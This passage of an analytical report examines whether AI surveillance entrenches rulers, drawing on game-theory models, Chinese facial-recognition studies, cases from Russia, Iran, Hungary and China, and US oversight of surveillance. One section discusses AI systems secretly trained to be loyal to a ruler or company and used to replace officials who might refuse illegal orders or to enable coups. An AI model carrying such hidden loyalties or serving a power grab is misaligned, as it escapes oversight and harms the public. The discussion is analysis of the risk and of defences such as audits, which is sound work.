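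In their worked example, r is also the chance that the government stops the opposition early, and p is the chance that the opposition, if not stopped, brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability (1 − r) × p. Effort costs the government r²/(2t) and the opposition p²/(2t), where t is the level of technology, so better technology lowers both costs.

The government does best by setting r = t × p, because a more active opposition is more worth stopping. The opposition does best by setting p = t × (1 − r), because there is less point in organising if the police will probably break up the group. Solving the two equations together gives

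r = t² / (1 + t²) and p = t / (1 + t²)

The table works these out for several levels of technology.

| Technology (t) | Chance the government stops the opposition early | Chance an opposition it fails to stop succeeds | Chance the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1.4% |

As the level of technology, t, rises, the government at first becomes more likely to fall and then much less likely, with the turning point at t ≈ 0.58. Dragu and Lupu describe this point as the level beyond which the opposition reduces its effort, but in their equations that happens only at t = 1. Between 0.58 and 1, the opposition's effort is still increasing, but the government's extra repression more than offsets it.

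In this example, the government is less likely to fall when both sides have the same tools than when it alone has them. At t = 1, it has a 25 per cent chance of falling. That chance drops to 4 per cent if the government needs only a quarter of the resources for the same effort. If both sides do, it drops to 1.4 per cent, because the government responds to a more capable opposition with even more repression. If only the opposition does, the chance still drops, to 16 per cent, but the government is worse off because it has to put so many more resources into repression.

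This assumes that a government willing to commit enough resources can stop almost any opposition. If courts or a shortage of reliable police instead keep r from going above 0.5, the opposition can put in full effort when technology doubles from t = 1 to t = 2, and the chance that the government falls rises from 25 to 50 per cent. Without the limit, that chance would drop to 8 per cent. Whether shared technology helps the opposition may therefore depend less on who has it than on whether anything restrains the government.

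The article also has a more general result that doesn't rely on these particular equations: better technology always increases preventive repression, whichever side it helps. Dragu and Lupu also expect movements like Poland's Solidarność to emerge less often, so researchers who study only the movements that did emerge will underestimate how much technology helps governments. Violence may decline at the same time because police have fewer protests to suppress, and the fall in killings could look like progress on human rights.

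Governments can also choose which tools people get. A new messaging app may help organisers more than it helps the police, while facial recognition does little for organisers. Dragu and Lupu predict that authoritarian governments will try to block tools like the first and promote tools like the second, and that governments able to do this will be harder to remove. Activists may still benefit from a new technology for a while, since they often learn to use it before a bureaucracy does.

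### Replacing the people who might refuse

In both models the government acts as a single person. In practice it needs people to read the reports, make the arrests and guard the checkpoints. Dragu and Lupu note that rulers have to pay these agents and can't be sure they will obey. The East German border guards are an example.

As described earlier, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. Once AI does these jobs, whoever trains or commands the systems decides whose orders they follow. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, discusses the argument in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

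Davidson and co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that answer only to them. Someone with access to the training process could give systems a secret loyalty that remains when other institutions, such as an army, adopt them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking or weapons design that nobody else can match.

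An illegal order is more likely to be stopped if it needs more people to carry it out. Suppose it requires 100 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing in a way that stops it, perhaps by telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the order succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. If it requires only ten people, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. But people don't decide independently. A soldier who sees others hold their fire is more likely to do the same. That makes refusal rarer but more dangerous to the ruler, because a whole unit may refuse together.

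Monitoring is easier to automate than most of a dictator's other work, since much of it consists of reading and watching. A government that uses AI to search messages doesn't need informers, who might change sides. Arrests are harder to automate because someone still has to detain people in person. A government could therefore automate its surveillance years before it could do without police. During that time the police could still refuse orders, but monitoring would help the government find the officers most likely to refuse.

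A more basic reply to Davidson and co-authors is that AI systems could also refuse illegal orders, if developers trained them to and nobody could secretly change the training. An army that replaced obedient soldiers with such systems would be harder to misuse. The argument therefore requires AI that is obedient to one person or group as well as capable, and it requires the people being replaced to cooperate, or at least not notice, while that obedience is set up. Davidson and co-authors accept this, and recommend audits for hidden loyalties, shared access to the most powerful systems, and rules against AI helping with coups.

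Fear of a coup could also encourage one. In an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, a reader suggested that leaders who believed in the danger might put their own allies in charge of AI labs, so that if anyone seized power, it would be their own side. The reader did not present this as a prediction. Another replied that only one person or a small group can win such a contest, so most people who join it should expect to lose.

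### Could totalitarian rule become permanent?

Even a ruler who needs almost nobody will eventually die. The economist Bryan Caplan focused on this in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. In extracts published in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he observes that Hitler's rule lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China let its people resume fairly normal lives after Mao. He asks whether totalitarian regimes have to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

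Caplan argues that how long a totalitarian state lasts depends on succession, and that the existence of freer countries makes succession harder. The state has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world, or it falls dangerously far behind its rivals. But what they learn may weaken their belief in the system. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government, because a world government would have no freer rivals.

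Caplan's example of such a technology is genetic testing, which a regime might use to exclude likely dissenters "instead of searching for skeptical thoughts", as Econlib quotes the chapter. AI monitoring would make searching for sceptical thoughts much easier, and a regime could apply it to the few hundred officials from whom the next leader will come. AI staff could also keep following a leader's instructions after the leader died, although someone would still have to interpret them in situations the leader hadn't foreseen.

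The historical evidence is thin, and some of it points the other way. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for 38 years after Stalin's death. By Caplan's definition the country was no longer totalitarian in those years, but its citizens had little more ability to vote the party out than before. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without opening up. So a regime can survive several successions without AI, and it can become milder without becoming easier to remove.

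According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, totalitarian states have usually fallen because of war, resistance or failed succession. Monitoring could help a regime suppress resistance and perhaps avoid a failed succession, but it would have done little to stop the armies that defeated Hitler.

A government that nobody could remove for 50 years would be entrenched by any practical standard, whether or not it could last for thousands of years. Another forum discussion, *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, is about the longer period. Someone asked for a plausible account of how such a state could last more than a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, and argued that genetic chance and bad choices of partner nearly always upset grand plans within a few generations. A reply suggested that a world government might use genetic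 engineering to make people more docile, and warned against relying on arguments from evolution when technology is so unpredictable.

### Governments, agencies, factions and companies

Caplan and Xu write about dictatorships, but an elected government faces a secret ballot, which lets people act on their private opinions without waiting for others. Pinochet lost this way, despite 15 years of fear. Silence alone shouldn't entrench a government while ballots stay secret and officials count them honestly. But an opposition also needs candidates, donors and volunteers, and monitoring can expose all of them. A government that drove out a few good organisers in close districts might keep power without frightening the general public.

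A security agency is entrenched when nobody can cut its powers or replace its leaders. To achieve this, it needs to deter only a few dozen legislators, judges and journalists, and any employee who might leak, not the whole public. Legislators may be unwilling to be the first to criticise an agency that could hold embarrassing information about them. Agencies could afford to watch so few people closely long before AI. AI would make a larger difference inside the agency, by doing the work of analysts who might otherwise have been hired and become whistleblowers.

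A **ruling faction** mainly needs to watch its own allies, since they have the weapons and offices to remove it. If rivals such as the army and the secret police each run their own monitoring, neither can easily plot against the other unseen. That may protect one faction from another, but it doesn't protect the public, whom both agencies then watch. If only one faction controls the system, it may be able to remove the leader as well as the leader's enemies.

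A **company** can't imprison its critics, but it can fire those who work for it. Granovetter expected teachers without secure jobs to wait for more colleagues to strike before joining than teachers with secure jobs would. Monitoring could raise that number or identify the strike's organisers. Competition normally limits what a company gains by this, because employees and customers can leave. It offers less protection if one company has much better AI than the rest, or if a government depends on that company's systems. If those systems had secret loyalties to the company's leaders, the leaders could gain influence over an army or police force that believed it controlled its own software. Competing products wouldn't reveal this, so someone outside the company would have to test the systems, with enough access to their training to know what to look for.

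## Whether AI surveillance has kept rulers in power

Most of the evidence on whether AI monitoring has helped keep a government in power comes from China, where local police have bought facial recognition since at least 2013. This evidence is more useful for judging the effect on local protests than the effect on the Communist Party's hold on power, because the party was never close to losing power in the years studied.

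### Facial recognition and unrest in Chinese cities

For *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues searched 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at all levels issued between 2013 and 2019, looking for purchases from 7,837 facial recognition firms. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 such contracts. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, the researchers used GDELT, a database of events extracted automatically from news reports. It recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

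Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture (an area usually centred on one city) had one standard deviation more unrest, or about 18 more events in a quarter, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition the next quarter, or about 0.7 of a contract. The standard deviation is far above the average of 2.4 events because unrest is very unevenly spread. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

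Measuring whether the purchases worked is harder. Police buy AI where there is trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. The researchers instead used variation in unrest caused by the weather, which the police don't control. They started with 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. The procedure could also account for unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, because when people are protesting in several cities, a thunderstorm may determine whether protests start in another.

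The main equation is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + prefecture + quarter

where AI is the facial recognition that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and weather is how much unrest the conditions would normally bring. The last two parts adjust for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes that affect all of China at once. The interesting number is c, which measures whether bad weather for the police matters less where they have more AI.

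The estimates are about 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, a one standard deviation change towards unrest-prone weather increases unrest by 0.92 standard deviations, or about 17 events. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the same change increases unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, or about 13 events, which is a quarter less.

The researchers repeated the calculation with other things in place of AI. The percentages below come from their coefficients, and the ranges cover four versions of the calculation with different adjustments for income, population and government revenue.

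| One standard deviation more of | Change in the effect of unrest-prone weather |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by security agencies | 25–29% smaller |
| The same, combined with surveillance cameras | 62–70% smaller |
| Cameras alone | No reliable change |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | 5% smaller, not statistically significant |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 1% smaller, not statistically significant |

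The article says that AI and cameras together produce a cut of half, but its own coefficients imply a larger cut. The last two rows are placebo tests. If well-run or modern cities simply had less unrest, facial recognition in hospitals, banks and schools should have seemed to work too. If police had cracked down in other ways after earlier unrest, that unrest should have weakened the effect of the weather. Neither happened, and adjusting for how many police a prefecture had hired left the result almost unchanged.

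### How much the result can bear

The result for AI alone is borderline, and in two of the four versions it just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The first placebo test is also less decisive than it looks, because the estimate for security agencies is imprecise. If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

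AI also made very little difference to unrest in average weather. One standard deviation more AI went with 0.15 fewer events a quarter in one version of the analysis and 0.04 fewer in another. Prefectures with more AI and cameras together had more unrest in such weather, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, probably because police had equipped the most restless places. So the study found that AI weakened one trigger of unrest, but it didn't find that heavily equipped places became quiet.

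The label "weather" also overstates the role of weather in the trigger. Weather alone did not strongly predict local unrest, and the measure works largely because it includes unrest elsewhere. The study therefore mostly tests whether prefectures with more AI were less likely to have unrest when other places did. Because AI was not randomly assigned to prefectures, those with more of it might have been less likely to have unrest for some reason the researchers didn't adjust for.

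The count of unrest is another problem. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and nearly half were threats, such as threats to boycott. The count comes from news reports, so censorship could lower it even if unrest stayed the same. The researchers reply that the Chinese government has not usually censored reports of local unrest, and that protests, demands and threats all gave similar results even though some are more politically sensitive than others.

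That defence may hold for 2014 to 2020, but it would not hold now. Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks political rights, recorded 3,704 acts of dissent in China in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025. Its *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded only 846 for the second quarter of 2026, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier. But in February the internet regulator ordered platforms to remove posts that incite "negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half. If the number of protests Freedom House can find is proportional to the number of posts, the fall in posts alone would have halved its count. A drop of only 45 per cent would then mean that real protests had risen by about 10 per cent. Anyone who used the counts from those months to test a new surveillance system would have concluded that it reduced protests,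 even if protests had risen.

In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest". The data don't show which people stayed home out of fear and which ones police stopped on the way. The data also end before police could use language models to read messages or search video, so they may be weak evidence about newer systems. The researchers attribute only "a component" of the Chinese government's overall coercive capacity to AI.

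### Arrests and public spending

Xu studied older and simpler technology. The first phase of the Golden Shield, finished in 2005, linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone blacklisted for taking complaints to higher officials booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties had by 2012.

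Xu compared changes in counties that had completed a phase with changes in counties that had not. After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts grew 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more in the counties with the system. Xu treats these figures as lower and upper bounds because they come from two methods with opposite biases. Xu identified the counties that had finished from a list of about 40 police bureaus that the ministry had commended for their work on the project. Commended bureaus may also be good at securing funding, and the spending data stop in 2007, so this result deserves less confidence than the one on arrests.

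To measure arrests, Xu used a list of political prisoners that a US government commission compiles with help from human rights groups. Pilot counties each went on to detain about 0.1 more people a year than other counties. Xu calls this almost a doubling, but it is closer to an increase of three quarters over the average of 0.13. Across all 660 pilot counties, that is about 60 more recorded prisoners a year. Many cases never reach the list, but the number is still small for a country of 1.4 billion, as Xu's theory of targeted repression would predict.

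The increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, though one of the two methods then gave an effect half as large. Before the cameras arrived, arrests in the last group of pilot counties had changed almost as they did elsewhere, which makes it more believable that the cameras caused the increase.

By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide, but can't tell which. The other counties may also have bought their own cameras, since the pilots were meant to demonstrate the cameras to all of them.

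After the first phase, security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more in a county with the system than in one without it, while welfare spending rose by about 31 million yuan less and agricultural spending by 10 million less. Education spending showed no clear difference. The shortfalls in welfare and agriculture together exceeded the extra security spending, so police budgets alone can't account for them. In the camera pilots, hospital beds fell by 2.4 per cent and grain output by 4.7 per cent relative to other counties, but welfare centres and school enrolment did not change. Grain output is a questionable measure of government generosity, because a county that is building over its farmland will grow less grain whatever the police are doing, and such a county might also be an obvious place to put cameras.

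### The people behind the cameras

Recent work on China suggests that AI may protect the government partly by making its human watchers work harder. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes the sociologist Han Zhang's research on 51,611 government contracts for systems that monitor citizens or the state's own front-line staff. These staff include grid workers, who watch a block of households and settle disputes there. They have to upload live photos to prove they are on patrol and carry phones that track them. Cities that monitored their grid workers this way then had fewer protests.

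The decrease was statistically significant, but cities that start checking on their workers may also have new leaders or stricter targets, which could have caused it. Checking on workers is still a plausible explanation. In Guo's research on neighbourhood workers, published by the Social Science Research Council, a worker lost one point for neglecting propaganda but between two and five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. Tracking workers' locations by phone makes such penalties easier to enforce.

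Guo found that both workers and cameras reduced the number of protests. This conflicts with *AI-tocracy* and with *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, where cameras alone had no reliable effect. The studies count different events in different years, so the disagreement may not mean much. Minxin Pei, who credits China's informers more than its cameras, told Cheung (2024) that the country practises preventive repression, in which the state acts before anything happens. If Pei is right about the informers, another government could buy the same software and get much less out of it.

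### Exports of surveillance AI

Many governments have bought AI surveillance. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which firms from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136 countries. Chinese firms made 250 of these deals and American firms made 215. Most American sales went to established democracies, while Chinese sales were split almost evenly between established democracies and other countries.

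Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation raised the chance of a deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points, but the chance did not rise in the two years before the unrest. There was no such pattern among established democracies or in American sales. Governments that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also tended to have elections that were less fair later on.

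Two other findings make it doubtful that the AI made elections worse. Elections also got worse in countries that had bought American systems during unrest, though that estimate is less precise, and purchases of Chinese weapons rose similarly during unrest. A ruler determined to stay in power will buy cameras and guns and also rig the vote. Beraja and colleagues likewise treat the imports and the worse elections as joint results of a move towards tighter control.

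The export study also has the most direct figures on entrenchment. Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese AI than the median during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If the imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 11 times in 100. Even a statistically significant gap could reflect the determination that led governments to buy the AI, rather than the effect of the AI itself.

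*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) argues that the danger is greatest in partly authoritarian countries. China spent decades building its networks of informants and committees, but a government without them can now buy a ready-made surveillance system. The equipment may also outlast the government that bought it. The warning is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the evidence from China, where technology seems to work best alongside a dense network of people. Nobody seems to have compared governments with strong and weak local policing that bought these systems.

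### Russia

Russia has one of the strongest facial recognition industries outside China, and Beraja and colleagues note that its government already uses the technology for political control. Moscow connected facial recognition to cameras in the metro. Police have used it to detain people after protests. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they have also used it to stop known protesters in the metro on days when a demonstration was expected. One man whom police traced with the technology in 2019 later won a case at the European Court of Human Rights.

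Press investigations have found hundreds of detentions in Russia in which facial recognition played a part. In 2022 alone, police detained people more than 19,000 times for opposing the war in Ukraine, mostly by seizing them in the street. A law passed that March set prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army, and hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. Large street protests stopped. In 2024 Vladimir Putin won another term in an election that no anti-war candidate was allowed to enter.

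Facial recognition probably helped prevent a second wave of protests, since it singled out people who had already shown they would protest. But the government had stopped the first wave by ordinary means. It also didn't need software to find its best-known opponent, Alexei Navalny, whom police arrested at passport control when he flew home in 2021.

### Iran

Iran's recent experience is closer to the automatic enforcement that Schneier and Penney expect. In September 2022 a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and protests spread across the country. Human rights groups say security forces killed more than 500 people. The courts also had several protesters executed. By early 2023 the protests had mostly stopped.

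The cameras became prominent after that. In April 2023 police announced that they would use them to identify unveiled women. Women received warnings by text message, and police impounded cars in which cameras or informants had spotted an unveiled woman. It is unclear how many warnings relied on face recognition rather than number plates or reports from the public.

Many women in Tehran kept appearing in public without a headscarf. In December 2024 the government held back a stricter law that parliament had passed, amid fears that it would restart the protests. So the monitoring failed at the narrow task of making women cover their hair. It may have helped police find organisers in 2022, but gunfire and executions did much more to end the protests, so monitoring was hardly the main reason the government survived.

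### China in November 2022

Surveillance did not prevent the protests against China's COVID lockdowns, though it should have been more likely to work there than almost anywhere else. In October 2022 a man hung banners criticising Xi Jinping from a bridge in Beijing. Police removed him quickly, but pictures of the protest spread. In late November, after a fire in a locked-down part of Ürümqi killed ten people, crowds in many cities held up blank sheets of paper, and some called for Xi to go. Carrozza and colleagues point out that the movement had been growing for months, despite heavy censorship and surveillance.

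One reason is that it had few organisers for the police to find. People who had never met shared a grievance because the same policy had locked them all in. Removing the people most willing to protest stops a protest when everyone else is waiting for them to start, but it does much less when one event angers millions of people in the same week.

The monitoring was more useful after the protests, when police used phone data to trace people who had been near them, then called or visited those people and detained some. In early December the government dropped most of its lockdown rules. The protests may have hastened this, though the virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns were ruining local budgets. The protesters got much of what they wanted on COVID but none of the political changes they wanted, and nobody in the leadership lost office.

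Manufacturers have since offered more specific tools. According to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*, the Chinese firm Dahua has sold cameras with an alarm that detects banners being unfurled. Nobody knows whether police had such an alarm at the bridge. It might have brought them there a few minutes sooner, but that would have mattered only if nobody had photographed the banner by then.

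### Budapest Pride in 2025

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches. It also let them use facial recognition to identify participants, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Police banned that year's march in Budapest. The mayor declared it a municipal event, which he said needed no permission, and by most estimates at least 100,000 people came on 28 June. It was the largest Pride the city had seen. Police did not break it up, and in July they said they would take no action against the marchers.

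The threat may have kept some people at home, particularly teachers or civil servants with more to lose than €500. But far more people came than usual, and many said they came because of the ban. The Hungarian law stated its purpose openly, and an experiment on Chinese opinion also found that people became less willing to accept digital surveillance when they learned that the state was using it for control (Chen and Zhan, 2025, *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*).

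The penalty was also mild, and the marchers were well protected. A city government backed the march, members of the European Parliament joined it, and everybody knew in advance that the crowd would be large. Facial recognition can make it easy to identify 100,000 people, but fining them would have meant 100,000 separate cases against voters less than a year before an election. A Russian who protests alone with a placard has none of these advantages. The difference between the two countries lies mostly in what police could do to people after identifying them.

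### Separating AI from older means

A ruler can use a plain list of names against opponents. In 2004 Venezuelans petitioned for a vote to remove President Hugo Chávez, and the government obtained the names of several million people who had signed. Officials distributed the names in a simple program called Maisanta. Xu cites research that found that earnings fell by 5 per cent and employment by 1.3 percentage points among those identified as opponents. Chávez stayed in power until he died in 2013. Anyone who argues that AI entrenches rulers should show that it does more than Maisanta did.

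The best evidence would come from places that have the same police, cameras and laws but get the AI at different times for reasons unrelated to unrest, such as a supplier's delivery schedule. If the AI itself makes a difference, police should start arresting organisers before protests instead of after them, and a city should need fewer officers for the same result. Software failures would be just as informative, for example if sanctions cut off a country's updates and recognition got worse in some cities but not in others. If protest returned only where the software had failed, AI was holding it down, but if nothing changed, the police and prisons were probably enough.

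Records of how police found each person they detained would also help. Police may have found a detainee through a face match, phone data, an informer, or an officer at the scene. Russian court files sometimes contain this information. A few thousand cases, sorted by date, would show whether software led police to people they would otherwise have missed or only saved them time.

Researchers would also need to measure whether rulers stay in power, and to count unrest in a way that censors can't alter, perhaps from satellite images of crowds or from strikes detected in factories' electricity use. In China, nobody can vote the mayor out, so fewer protests may only mean that officials hear fewer complaints. A better test would use countries that hold elections the government could still lose. If AI protects rulers there, then after a country buys it, opposition parties should lose organisers and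 candidates and win fewer seats, even where votes are counted honestly. Researchers would have to compare these governments with others that were equally determined to stay in power but couldn't get the software, because determined governments last longer anyway.

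## Which checks on surveillance held in the United States

China and Russia offer little evidence about which checks work, because nobody outside either government could stop its monitoring. In the United States, courts, Congress, journalists and companies have all tried to limit surveillance, and enough files are now public to compare the results. In the table, the delay is the time from the start of each expansion of surveillance until outsiders had solid information about it.

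| Expansion | Began | How outsiders learned, and the delay | What acted against it | What stopped | What survived or returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO, FBI operations against political groups | 1956 | Burglars took FBI files in 1971 (15 years) | The press, then a Senate inquiry and a new law | The operations, and most wiretaps without a court order | Wiretaps without court orders, from 2001 |
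| Wiretaps without court orders | 2001 | Press report in 2005 (4 years) | Justice Department lawyers, then the press | One part, for about four months | Most of it, under a 2008 law |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | Press report in 2006 (5 years), leaked court order in 2013 (nearly 12) | The press, an oversight board, an appeals court and Congress | Bulk collection, in 2015 | A narrower programme, until 2019 |
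| Total Information Awareness, research on searching databases | 2002 | The Pentagon described it publicly (under a year) | Congress, through the budget | The programme and its office | Some of the research, in secret |
| Section 702, collection of foreigners' messages from American companies | 2008 | The law was public, and leaked files showed how agencies used it in 2013 (5 years) | The surveillance court and Justice Department auditors, then Congress | Most of the FBI's reported searches for Americans, and the law itself in June 2026 | Collection, until about March 2027 |
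| Buying personal data from brokers | By 2017 | Press report in 2020 (about 3 years) | No national check | Nothing nationally | All of it |

### COINTELPRO and the 1978 law

The FBI started COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", in 1956 to disrupt the American Communist Party. It later used the same methods against civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents planted false stories, sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, and mailed Martin Luther King a letter that he read as a demand that he kill himself. Many of these tactics resembled the Stasi's "decomposition".

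In March 1971 a small group of activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers. One memo encouraged agents to interview more dissidents to convince people that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". The FBI wanted a chilling effect and saw interviews as an easy way to produce one. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended COINTELPRO the following month.

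The wider inquiry came only after another disclosure, in December 1974, when *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. A month later the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church. The committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters over 20 years, and that three telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since 1945.

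Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The act generally required the government to persuade a new, secret court that a person was probably an agent of a foreign power before wiretapping them in the United States for foreign intelligence. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1972 that wiretaps against purely domestic threats needed a warrant.

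As far as anyone knows, these rules held for 23 years. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly allowed the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without asking the court for approval. In March 2004 several senior Justice Department lawyers, including Goldsmith, refused to approve part of the programme and prepared to resign. Bush suspended the part they objected to most, the bulk collection of records about internet messages. By July the surveillance court had approved that collection under another law.

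The public learned about the wiretaps in December 2005 from *The New York Times*, which had held the story for more than a year at the government's request. After a public debate, Congress passed a law that legalised most of what the NSA had been doing and gave the agencies more power than they had under the 1978 rules. This is mixed evidence for Goldsmith's argument that checks constrained the president after 2001. The lawyers' refusal forced a change, but the collection resumed within months.

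### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon research programme to find terrorists by searching travel, financial, medical and other records for patterns. Its office opened in January 2002 under John Poindexter, an admiral whose conviction in the Iran-Contra affair had been overturned on appeal. The office's logo showed an eye on top of a pyramid looking at the globe.

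Poindexter described the programme publicly at a conference that August, and newspapers reported on it in November. In early 2003, Congress passed a measure proposed by Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, that barred the Pentagon from using the system on Americans without congressional approval. The Pentagon changed the first word of the programme's name to "Terrorism". In September, Congress removed the funding and closed the office, before the system had gone into general use.

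Part of the research continued, however, because the classified section of the same budget law allowed some tools to go ahead for use against foreigners. In 2006 the *National Journal* reported that several projects had been renamed and moved to a research unit linked to the NSA. Congress had stopped the programme it could discuss in public, but outsiders could no longer follow some of the tools.

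### Phone records

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in October 2001 on Bush's order. From 2006, the surveillance court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a law passed after the September 11 attacks. Phone companies sent the NSA a daily record of who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. *USA Today* reported the existence of a call database in 2006, but the government didn't confirm it.

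The court did restrict the NSA's searches while the program was secret, though the public didn't learn of this until 2013. In early 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton ordered the NSA to get approval for each search. Six months later, after the NSA had changed its procedures, the court lifted that requirement.

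Some members of Congress also knew but couldn't say so. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Secrecy rules kept Wyden from contradicting him. Three months later *The Guardian* published a court order from Snowden's files that required Verizon, a phone company, to hand over all its customers' call records.

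In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog inside the executive branch, published its review of the programme. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a militant group in Somalia, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. By three votes to two, the board also judged the programme illegal.

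A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 didn't authorise the bulk collection of phone records. The section was due to expire on 1 June unless Congress renewed it. On 2 June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to ask for those connected to particular suspects.

The new programme was narrower but still broad. In 2017 the NSA used orders covering 40 targets to collect 534 million call records, many of them duplicates, or about 13 million per target. In 2018 it deleted three years of records because the companies had sent data it had no right to receive, and it shut the programme down in early 2019. The oversight board later found that the new programme had cost $100 million and led to one foreign intelligence investigation.

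This is the clearest success among the American cases, but the programme was unusually easy to give up because the records had produced so little. Section 702 is a harder test, since its defenders can point to more benefits.

### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The surveillance court approved general rules once a year instead of approving each target. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024.

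When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search without a warrant for an American's name or email address in its share of the data, which covers about 3 per cent of targets, or roughly 10,600.

The counts below come from several government reports. The 2021 figure includes repeated searches for the same term, while later figures count each term once, so the drop from 2021 to 2022 is partly due to the change in counting method.

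| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

According to an opinion article in Deseret News, the surveillance court found "persistent and widespread violations" in the FBI's searches. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia entry, lists more than 278,000 improper searches from 2020 to early 2022. FBI staff had searched for information on protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

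The FBI responded by changing its software so that searches excluded Section 702 data unless the user asked for it, and by requiring lawyers or supervisors to approve more searches. In April 2024 a reform law, RISAA, made such rules binding, required the Justice Department to audit every search for an American, and banned most searches for ordinary crimes. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

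Democratic congressman Himes argues that the law made more than 50 reforms and strengthened protections for Americans. The published counts support this, since reported searches fell by 90 per cent in 2024. They rose by 34 per cent in 2025, which ODNI calls a slight increase, but remained far below their earlier level.

However, the counts leave out an unknown number of searches. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that in August 2024 Justice Department auditors discovered a "filtering" tool that let FBI staff find Americans' messages without recording a search, giving a reason or getting approval. The department shut it down in early 2025. According to press reports, the surveillance court found a year later that the FBI was using a similar tool and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too.

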